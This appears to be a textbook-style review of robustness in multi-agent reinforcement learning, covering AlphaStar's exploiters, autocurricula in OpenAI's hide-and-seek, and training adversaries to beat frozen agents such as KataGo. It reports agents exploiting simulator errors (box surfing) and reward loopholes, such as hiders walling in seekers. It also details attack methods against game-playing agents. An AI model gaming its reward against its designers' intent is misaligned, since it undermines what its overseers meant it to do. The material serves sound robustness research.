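To test whether exploiters were worth training, Vinyals and colleagues trained three smaller leagues on one map with one race. They rated the main agents by Elo and compared the leagues by relative population performance. This measure, from Balduzzi and colleagues, evaluates how well one league's best mixture of agents does against another's. A league scores well if its mixture exploits the other league and is hard to exploit.

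| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter improved results on both measures by a large amount. But the test opponents for the Elo ratings included the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full training run, so the third league had practised against similar opponents. These experiments also stopped after 10<sup>10</sup> steps, about a twentieth of what each agent completed in the full run, so they provide little evidence about how useful exploiters remain once the main agents are very strong.

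For the full run, Vinyals and colleagues built 17 validation agents that took no part in the league. They trained these without exploiters and gave each one a fixed, hand-picked human strategy, such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets close to the enemy base in the first minutes. As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of the validation agents, and the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as signs that the main agents were growing more robust.

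The validation agents followed known strategies and did not look for weaknesses, but they still provide stronger evidence than the decline of the main exploiters. A freshly reset exploiter has about 22 hours to catch up with main agents that have been training for weeks, so it may fail because the main agents have no weakness left or because it ran out of time to find one. Win rates alone do not distinguish these cases.

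### Exploiters that cannot catch up

The shortage of time becomes severe with less hardware. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent for one race, Zerg, and one map. Their system generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. At that rate, one training period of AlphaStar's length would have taken more than ten days, and the league would have contained very few players. With shorter periods, the exploiters started over before they could threaten the main agent, and the problem grew as the main agent improved. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few unit types.

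Han and colleagues responded by starting some exploiters from specialists, which were copies of the imitation network refined on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy. They also let an exploiter that had finished a training period resume from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualified, it resumed from the one closest to 50%, and if none did, it started over from its imitation network. Han and colleagues also considered always resuming from the strongest earlier exploiter, but this could fill the league with many strong copies of one strategy and destabilise the main agent's training.

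The researchers also helped the main agent. A few hand-written rules taught it basic responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the agent's version from about 12 hours earlier, which sped up its progress.

In week-long comparisons, main agents trained against the varied exploiters were more robust than those from the plain copy of AlphaStar's league, although the league as a whole improved only slightly. After 57 days of training with one main agent and eight exploiters, the main agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. It played without AlphaStar's camera restriction, and the Grandmaster who won a game remarked that it was poor at handling several fights at once. The exploiters stayed competitive until the end of training, and a few of the latest ones still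 beat the main agent in more than half of their games.

### Using the main agent's own estimates

Another way to save time is to give exploiters more frequent feedback. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether it won, and has to work out which of its many actions mattered. But its opponent is a frozen network, and the developers can read that network's estimate of its own prospects at any moment. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use this estimate as a reward:

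r′ = r − α · γ · max<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>main</sub>(s′, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the situation after the exploiter's action, and Q<sub>main</sub>(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its final result if it takes action a. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α sets the estimate's weight. The extra term is dropped when the game ends. The exploiter thus earns more for actions that leave the main agent with a low estimate of its own result.

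Bairamian and colleagues shift the extra term so that it is never above zero, because an exploiter that could collect positive rewards at every step might prolong the game to gather them instead of winning. In a game scored from −1 to 1, suppose the main agent estimates its expected score at 0.6. Ignoring the discount, the shifted term is −0.6 − 1 = −1.6 before it is multiplied by α. If the exploiter's next action lowers the estimate to −0.6, the term becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With α at 0.01, the two penalties are 0.016 and 0.004, small enough that the final result still matters most.

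How well the method works depends on how accurate the opponent's evaluation is. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect player, an exploiter that learned only from that evaluation did as well as the mixed version. In Connect Four, where the opponent looked just three moves ahead, the evaluation-only exploiter averaged a score of about −0.75, while the mixed version learned faster than an ordinary exploiter. In a boxing game, a simple reward for each punch landed worked better than either.

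The main test used *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. Bairamian and colleagues trained a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and no human data, on two graphics processors and one machine running the game. An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. Over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters and the ordinary method produced 13. The new league's best main agent then won 66% to 80% of 1,000 duels against each of the best main agents from leagues with other exploiters. Those opponents had not been trained to beat it, so the result shows it was stronger but not necessarily harder to exploit.

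This reward may also be poorly suited to finding blind spots. In a blind spot, the main agent may estimate that it is winning when it is about to lose, as the AlphaZero replica did in the Go games of Timbers and colleagues. The extra reward then pushes the exploiter away from the situations it should seek. A small α limits this effect because the exploiter can still learn from the eventual win, but the extra reward helps most with weaknesses already reflected in the main agent's estimate.

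### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang, Wu and colleagues describe another difficulty besides time in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that searching the whole range of strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters one strategy from a set of 193 extracted from human games and keeps it fixed until the next reset.

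At each reset, an exploiter gets one of three assignments:

- With 50% probability, it starts from the imitation network and receives a strategy that the main agent executes poorly. This is meant to reveal gaps in the main agent's strategic range.
- With 30% probability, it starts from the main agent's current parameters and receives one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. It can then refine the details of play until it finds mistakes in the main agent's handling of units.
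- With 20% probability, it trains without an assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar.

Rare strategies were hard to learn with AlphaStar's rewards, which measured how closely the whole sequence of buildings and units matched the target. An exploiter could score well by producing the common items and skipping the crucial one. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake and pushed the policy towards the item it had missed. On six rare strategies, exploiters trained with the old reward never completed the sequence correctly. Those trained with the new method built the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of cases where all earlier items were correct.

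ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what they have seen, and rewards them when scouting improves the prediction. Huang and colleagues added this because AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in its published Battle.net games, and Grandmasters had beaten it easily with cannon rushes. Vinyals and colleagues had listed the cannon rush among their validation strategies, so improving against those strategies did not guarantee a defence against skilled people using the same idea.

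After ten days of training with equal hardware, the two main agents played every agent from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar rebuilt | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any opponent | 1% | 44% |

The average win rates differ by 14 percentage points and the lowest by 43. Someone looking only at the average would miss that some opponent beat the rebuilt AlphaStar almost every time. The rebuilt agent had far less training than DeepMind's original, so its lowest win rate of 1% does not apply to the original. In shorter, five-day runs that compared only main agents, the lowest win rate was 6% for the rebuilt AlphaStar, 21% with the new exploiters, 19% with opponent prediction and 50% with both.

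Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated-play test that DeepMind had not. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, on one map with one race. The players could watch replays between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses in different ways. Two of the players had chosen to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they gained experience, and it finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. But because its win rate fell over the series, 20 games may be too few to show where it would have settled.

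## Letting rival teams set each other's tasks

AlphaStar's developers had to decide which agents would look for weaknesses, whom they would play and when they would start over. In some games, agents face pressure to improve even without appointed exploiters, because two teams have opposite goals and every improvement by one makes the other's task harder.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of new tasks that competing learners create for each other as they improve. They imagine someone alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones get in the way, turns the task into Go, which people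 have played for millennia.

In an autocurriculum, each player's changes in strategy create new tasks for the other, so researchers don't have to design each task themselves. When one player changes strategy, the policy that scored highest against the old strategy may score badly against the new one. The other player then has to try new behaviour to keep earning the same reward, so it explores without a bonus for exploring.

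But the tasks don't necessarily become harder. Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum can keep returning to earlier challenges, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

### The rules of hide-and-seek

The best-known example is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek between simulated agents, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. The playing area contains walls and rooms in random positions, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps.

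Agents can move, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 range sensors around its body.

A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. After that, each hider receives +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the playing area lose 10 points, but the reward isn't based directly on boxes, ramps or building.

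All the agents used the same neural network, though each acted only on its own observations. They trained by self-play, so hiders and seekers improved together.

### Six stages of strategy

The agents went through six stages. The episode counts are approximate totals since the start of training, where one episode is one game.

| Stage | Episodes | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
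| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort and jump in |
| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before building |

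Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, and they can do this even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. If it then grabs the box and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

The agents also learned to cooperate, since the reward depended on the whole team. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same fort. When they defended against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

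### Weaknesses that nobody had used yet

Each team fixed only the weaknesses that the other had learned to use. Seekers could have used ramps to get into the hiders' forts from the beginning, but hiders didn't move the ramps away until seekers started to climb them. Unlocked boxes were also a weakness, but hiders left them unlocked for about 270 million episodes after learning to defend against ramps, because no seeker had yet worked out how to ride one.

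During that time, the hiders had a blind spot that games against their current opponents would not have revealed. Baker and colleagues missed it too. They had expected ramp defence to be the last stage and were surprised when two more followed. They list surfing among several ways the agents exploited small errors in the environment's design. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation. A designer listing dangerous strategies in advance would probably have left out surfing, since it should not have been possible.

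Surf defence did not fully solve the problem either. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues think a seventh stage is unlikely in this version of the game, which is plausible given how few objects it has, but they had also expected the fourth stage to be the last.

Small changes to the rules led to more unexpected strategies. In one variant, seekers earned points by eating food pellets, and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This worked very well under the reward as written, but it wasn't the behavior the researchers had wanted to encourage.

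Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, because the reward curve and ratings against past versions would not have shown whether an agent had learned something new or only refined an old skill.

### How much the sequence depended on the set-up

The later stages appeared only with enough data per training update. Baker and colleagues normally used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play, each ten steps long, and reached ramp defence in about 34 hours. A batch of 32,000 took longer but needed about the same number of episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. A developer who tried only those two sizes could have wrongly concluded that the game had no interesting strategies.

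Training also relied on information that the agents did not have during play. In the main experiments, a separate network estimated future rewards from the full state of the environment. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to what the agent could observe, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

Variety in the environment also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, games with one to three agents per team reached four stages, and games with only one agent per team reached two. In some of the simpler versions, hiders never built forts and instead carried boxes around as shields. Walls probably make fort building easier to discover, because a hider in a room may only need to block a doorway.

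Agents that already know about ramps and shelters can reach some of these strategies much sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained model that received rendered images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the agents wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10. *AgentGarten* cautions against reading this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started from random networks. The pretrained model's training data may even have included descriptions of the original experiment. Prior knowledge, like the human games in AlphaStar's training, makes familiar strategies easier to find, but it may not help with one as odd as box surfing.

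### Whether the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything useful for other tasks. They trained the network further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, except that for the counting task they trained only a new output layer. They compared it with a randomly initialized network and one pretrained to explore unfamiliar situations.

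| Task | Result of pretraining on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find and lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploration network |
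| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the random network, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building forts. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. Networks from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well on the construction tasks as networks from later stages. Scores on the return-to-start task did improve with each stage, and the final network scored 20% higher than the first.

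These are small gains on a few tasks, with three training runs for most of them. They suggest that an agent can go through a long autocurriculum and still learn mainly how to deal with particular opponents in a particular game.

### Capture the Flag and population-based training

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents trained against a larger variety of opponents and maps. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained them in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*, as described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams of two try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop the flag if they are carrying it. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's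 points, and each training game used a new random map.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at the same time, whereas in the PSRO method each policy stops learning when it joins the pool. One of the main divisions Zhang and colleagues draw among self-play methods is between those that add finished policies one by one and those that keep training the whole population.

The training of the 30 agents, known as population-based training, repeats four steps:

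1. Each agent plays with and against agents of similar skill and updates its network by reinforcement learning.
2. From time to time, the system compares the agent with another member of the population and uses their ratings to estimate which would win.
3. If the difference is large enough, with 70% as the threshold for the win probability, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward settings and learning settings.
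4. Each copied setting has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

The reward settings are needed because agents that received only the final win or loss as a reward learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward:

r<sub>t</sub> = w(ρ<sub>t</sub>)

Here ρ<sub>t</sub> is the game event at time t, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and w assigns a value to each of 13 kinds of event. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these internal rewards, while copying and changing the settings favours values of w that lead to more wins. Early in training, the agents' settings gave a high reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled.

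Population-based training does not look for weaknesses as a league does. Suppose one of the 30 agents develops an odd strategy that beats the best agent but loses to most of the others. AlphaStar's league would keep a frozen copy of that agent as a training opponent. In population-based training, the agent's low rating would probably cause it to copy a stronger agent, and the strategy would disappear. Jaderberg and colleagues say their method is limited by the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

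### Human testers with time to practise

In a tournament with 40 experienced human players on unfamiliar maps, the agents won more often than even the strong humans. A team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a team of two agents. Some of this advantage came from accuracy and speed, as the agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted to a new opponent in about half the time. But they still won more often than humans when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level.

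Jaderberg and colleagues then asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers could talk to each other and played repeatedly against the same pair of agents, which no longer learned. On one complex map the agents had not seen in training, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes.

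This strategy did not carry over to random maps. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

The same agents lost on the fixed map, which suggests that the varied maps had not made them generally robust. Changing the map also kept the testers from learning the agents' routes, so the weakness may have remained but become much harder to exploit. The fixed-map test is more relevant to an agent that opponents can study in one place for a long time. Only one pair of testers took part, so other people might have found a strategy that worked on every map.

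### Choosing the map and the opponent together

Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek varied their environments at random. This is simple, but it rarely produces the map on which a given opponent is hardest to beat. An empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses the environment and the opponent as a pair.

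It ranks pairs by regret, the difference between the best score that any policy could achieve and the score that the learner achieves:

regret(θ, π′) = V<sub>θ</sub>(π\*, π′) − V<sub>θ</sub>(π, π′)

Here θ is the environment, π′ the opponent, π the learner's policy and π\* the best policy for that environment and opponent. V<sub>θ</sub> is the average score in that environment. Regret is more useful than the loss rate because it excludes situations in which nobody could do better. For example, if a wall completely separates the two players in a tagging game, no learner could score, so the regret is zero.

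Samvelyan and colleagues give an example with three opponents and four environments. The entries are the learner's regret for each pair.

| Opponent | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A system that chooses the map and opponent separately picks the ones with the highest average regret, map 3 and opponent C, a pair with a regret of 0.4. It misses the learner's greatest weakness, opponent A on map 1, where the regret is 0.6, because neither that map nor that opponent looks especially difficult on average.

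MAESTRO finds such pairs by keeping a population of frozen past versions of the learner, each with its own list of environments in which the learner's regret is high. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an opponent, usually the one whose list contains the environment with the highest regret. Every other opponent keeps a small minimum probability.
2. Decide at random whether to use an environment from that opponent's list or to generate a new one.
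3. If the environment comes from the list, play there and update the learner's policy.
4. If it is new, play there only to estimate the regret, and add it to the list if the estimate is high enough.
5. Periodically add a frozen copy of the learner to the population, with an empty list.

Each opponent has its own list because an environment that is hard against one opponent may be easy against another. The opponents are frozen because regret estimates for an opponent that is still learning would soon be out of date. If there is only one environment, the method becomes a form of PFSP that uses regret instead of win rates.

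Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on laser tag in small mazes and on a two-car racing game, comparing it with six combinations of existing methods that chose environments and opponents separately. The resulting agents played each other on 13 laser tag levels and 21 racetracks that humans had designed and none of these agents had trained on. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results. On a smaller selection of the levels and tracks, they also beat specialist agents that had trained only on the one being tested.

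MAESTRO's laser tag curriculum at first used mostly larger mazes with more walls, which were harder to navigate. As the opponents became stronger, it shifted to smaller mazes with many walls, where the players met sooner and more often.

These tests measured performance against agents from other training methods, none of which had trained to exploit MAESTRO's agents. Samvelyan and colleagues do prove a worst-case guarantee. If training reaches equilibrium in a game where both players see everything, the learner plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment the curriculum uses. But they leave open when training would reach equilibrium. Like any pool of a learner's past versions, MAESTRO's population also lacks strategies the learner never discovered.

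The regret values are estimates as well, because nobody knows the best policy for each pair. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes how reward-based scores can miss a promising task. In a StarCraft battle, a team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so a score based on results didn't show that it was close to winning. A model given video of the battle selected the same task for further training, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues tested their method on cooperative teams, whereas MAESTRO covers only two-player zero-sum games.

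## Testing a finished agent by training an adversary against it

To find out how badly a finished agent can lose, a developer has to train an opponent specifically to beat it. Researchers call this opponent the adversary, and they call the agent under test the victim. The test usually goes as follows:

1. Freeze the victim, so that it no longer learns.
2. State what access the attacker has. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Grey-box access also allows running the victim's network on any input, and white-box access includes the network's weights.
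3. Train the adversary in games against the victim, using only the adversary's own moves as training data.
4. If the victim is too strong at first, start with a weaker version and raise its strength in steps.
5. Measure the adversary's win rate, including in settings that it did not meet in training, such as a victim that searches for longer.

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment:

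T<sub>adv</sub>(s, a) = T(s, a, a<sub>v</sub>), with a<sub>v</sub> drawn from π<sub>v</sub>(s)

Here T produces the next situation from the current situation s and both players' actions, a is the adversary's action, and π<sub>v</sub> is the victim's policy. The policy with the highest reward in this one-player problem is a best response to the victim. Freezing the victim is also realistic. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have validated it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

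### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. The victims had trained against past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries had black-box access to the victims and earned a reward only for winning. They trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores.

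In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% while lying on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

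| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversary almost every time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The adversary's unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain its wins, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims, so beating those victims took less skill.

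The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. The humanoid adversary controlled 24 of the victim's inputs and the ant 15. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

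These victims played far below human level, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Testing this required an attack that could work against a superhuman program.

### Victim-play and adversarial search

Wang and colleagues developed such an attack for KataGo and called the training procedure victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and trains only on data from its own turns. If KataGo's turns were included, the adversary would learn to imitate KataGo.

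The adversary starts with random network weights, partly because the attackers assume they have no access to KataGo's weights and partly because a fresh start encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of refining normal play. It loses nearly all its early games but can still learn from them, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board.

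The adversary also searches before each move. An ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent were the searching program itself, which is a poor guess if the opponent has a blind spot. Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) instead samples the victim's moves from the probabilities given by the victim's own network. It selects the adversary's moves by much the same score as AlphaZero.

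Suppose a move wins if the victim passes and loses after any other reply, and the victim's network gives passing a probability of 90%. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the replies that refute the move and values it at close to −1. A-MCTS weights each reply by the victim's probabilities and values the move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The adversary will therefore play moves that would lose against a competent player.

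This prediction is less accurate if the victim also searches, because the search may correct the network's first choice. A recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim uses 4,096, one move can take about 2.5 million visits.

Simulating only part of the victim's search takes less compute and is sometimes enough. Wang and colleagues examined five positions in which the adversary had made a losing mistake in a won game against a victim using a million visits. When the adversary simulated only 10 victim visits, it found the right move in two of the positions, and with 100 visits it found the right move in a third. The other two required 10,000 and 100,000 visits.

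The longer of their two curricula had 28 stages. The adversary first played a small, early KataGo network without search, then ten later networks, and finally the last of these with search budgets that rose from 2 to 131,072 visits. It moved to the next stage after winning more than half of its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary against victims using up to 10 million visits and against other Go programs. Such tests are necessary because an adversary can also overfit. Another of their adversaries won nearly every game against the newest network, but its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22% during training.

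### Approximate best response

Approximate best response, a similar method by Timbers and colleagues, builds on an earlier test for poker programs that combined a shallow search with hand-written poker knowledge. It replaces that knowledge with a trained network so that it can also work in other games. Like A-MCTS, it uses the victim's policy during the search. Its curriculum raises the victim's search budget, while Wang and colleagues' curriculum also goes through earlier versions of the victim.

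Approximate best response beat the AlphaZero replica, the one that misjudged nearly full Go boards, in 90% of games when the replica did not search and in 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The replica is not public and has never played humans, so Wang and colleagues estimate its strength from chains of ratings between other programs. They place it, at 800 visits, somewhere between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman. The result therefore left open whether a clearly superhuman program would lose in the same way.

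In smaller games, the adversary can work without search. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. They trained small networks against frozen copies of Solly in a three-player version. A player that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The adversaries earned about 1 unit per round against a barely trained Solly, but only about 0.25 against later versions.

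A network with layers four times as large did no better, so size probably didn't limit the adversaries. But the larger network used the same learning method, so it may have missed the same exploits. In the two-player version, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against its adversary and 48% of 100 hands against elite human players. This difference could easily be due to chance, because so few hands were played against humans.

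### Searching for bad starting positions

Training an adversary can take a lot of computation. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) introduces MADRID, which instead looks for starting positions that the victim plays badly. The researchers tested it on TiZero, an agent for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days.

Like MAESTRO, MADRID uses regret, the gap between the best possible score and the victim's score. Since nobody knows the best policy, it uses 51 reference policies, consisting of 48 saved versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots:

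regret(θ) ≈ V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>R</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>) − V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>T</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>)

Here θ is the starting position of the ball and the 20 outfield players, π<sub>R</sub> is a reference policy and π<sub>T</sub> is TiZero. V<sub>θ</sub> is the average result of the first policy against the second, where a goal counts as +1, a conceded goal as −1 and no goal as 0. If a reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero does not score against itself, the estimated regret is 1. The best policy would do at least as well as the reference policy, so the true regret is at least as high as the estimate, apart from random error.

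MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the starting position with the highest regret so far, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored starting position and its reference policy.
2. Shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Estimate the regret from four repetitions of a short game, which lasts 128 steps instead of the 3,000 in a full match.
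4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. Many of the mistakes were easy to recognise. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

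MADRID needs no access to the victim's network, and its examples are easy to interpret. But it does not show that an opponent could bring about these starting positions in a real match. Four repetitions are also few for a game with so much chance, and because the search keeps the highest estimates, it will tend to keep some that are high only by luck.

### What a win or a failed attack shows

A best response scores at least as well against the victim as any adversary that researchers manage to train. The adversary's result is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, which is the best response's gain over the value of the game:

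u(π<sub>adv</sub>, π<sub>v</sub>) − v\* ≤ exploitability(π<sub>v</sub>)

In Go, if each player takes black equally often, the value v\* is 0. An adversary that wins 65% of games has an average score of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3 and could be as high as the maximum of 1.

A failed attack puts no useful upper bound on how exploitable the victim is, because the adversary may have trained too briefly or settled on a poor strategy. The runner almost never lost to blockers that moved at random or lay still, so a developer who tested only against those would have missed the weakness that let the trained adversary win 86% of its games.

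An adversary that beats its victim may have found a specific weakness, or it may just be a stronger player. Wang and colleagues therefore applied their non-transitivity test, which an adversary passes if it loses to people whom the victim beats. A Go novice on their team beat the adversary. They also opened it to the public on a Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage against people because it used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries did not transfer well even between versions of KataGo.

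Researchers also need to report how much computation the attack took, because someone could beat KataGo just by training an ordinary Go program for longer. The number of training games is a poor substitute for measuring computation. Wang and colleagues' main adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo but used 14% as much computation, mostly because its later opponents searched so much.

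Even the adversary's share of computation depends on how it is calculated. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the same adversary's share at 10%, because it uses a higher estimate of the computation needed to train KataGo. It also counts the computation used to train any earlier adversary that a new one builds on. For one attack on a smaller Go program, this brought the total to 467% of the computation used to train the victim, although the additional training alone came to about 73%.

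### Three standards of robustness

Building a program that always plays Go perfectly is infeasible, so requiring zero exploitability makes little sense. Tseng and colleagues instead define three standards that a real program might meet.

An agent is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not have prevented its failures by taking over at the right moments. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer chooses these moments, because an amateur could not outplay a Go program for a whole game or know when it was about to blunder. To show that the agent is not human-robust, the person must do substantially better than it without hindsight, consistently and on purpose. Requiring purpose excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves on capturing stones that are already lost, which happens to spoil certain traps, but they stop doing this as they improve.

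A victim's training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against it, without using more computation per move than the victim. An attack gives only an upper bound, because nobody can try every training method. If an adversary wins 65% of games after using 10% of the victim's training computation, the victim's robustness at p = 0.35 is at most 10% of the computation used to train it. At p = 0.5, robustness can never exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and get an equal opponent, and it is zero if the attacker has white-box access and can copy the victim.

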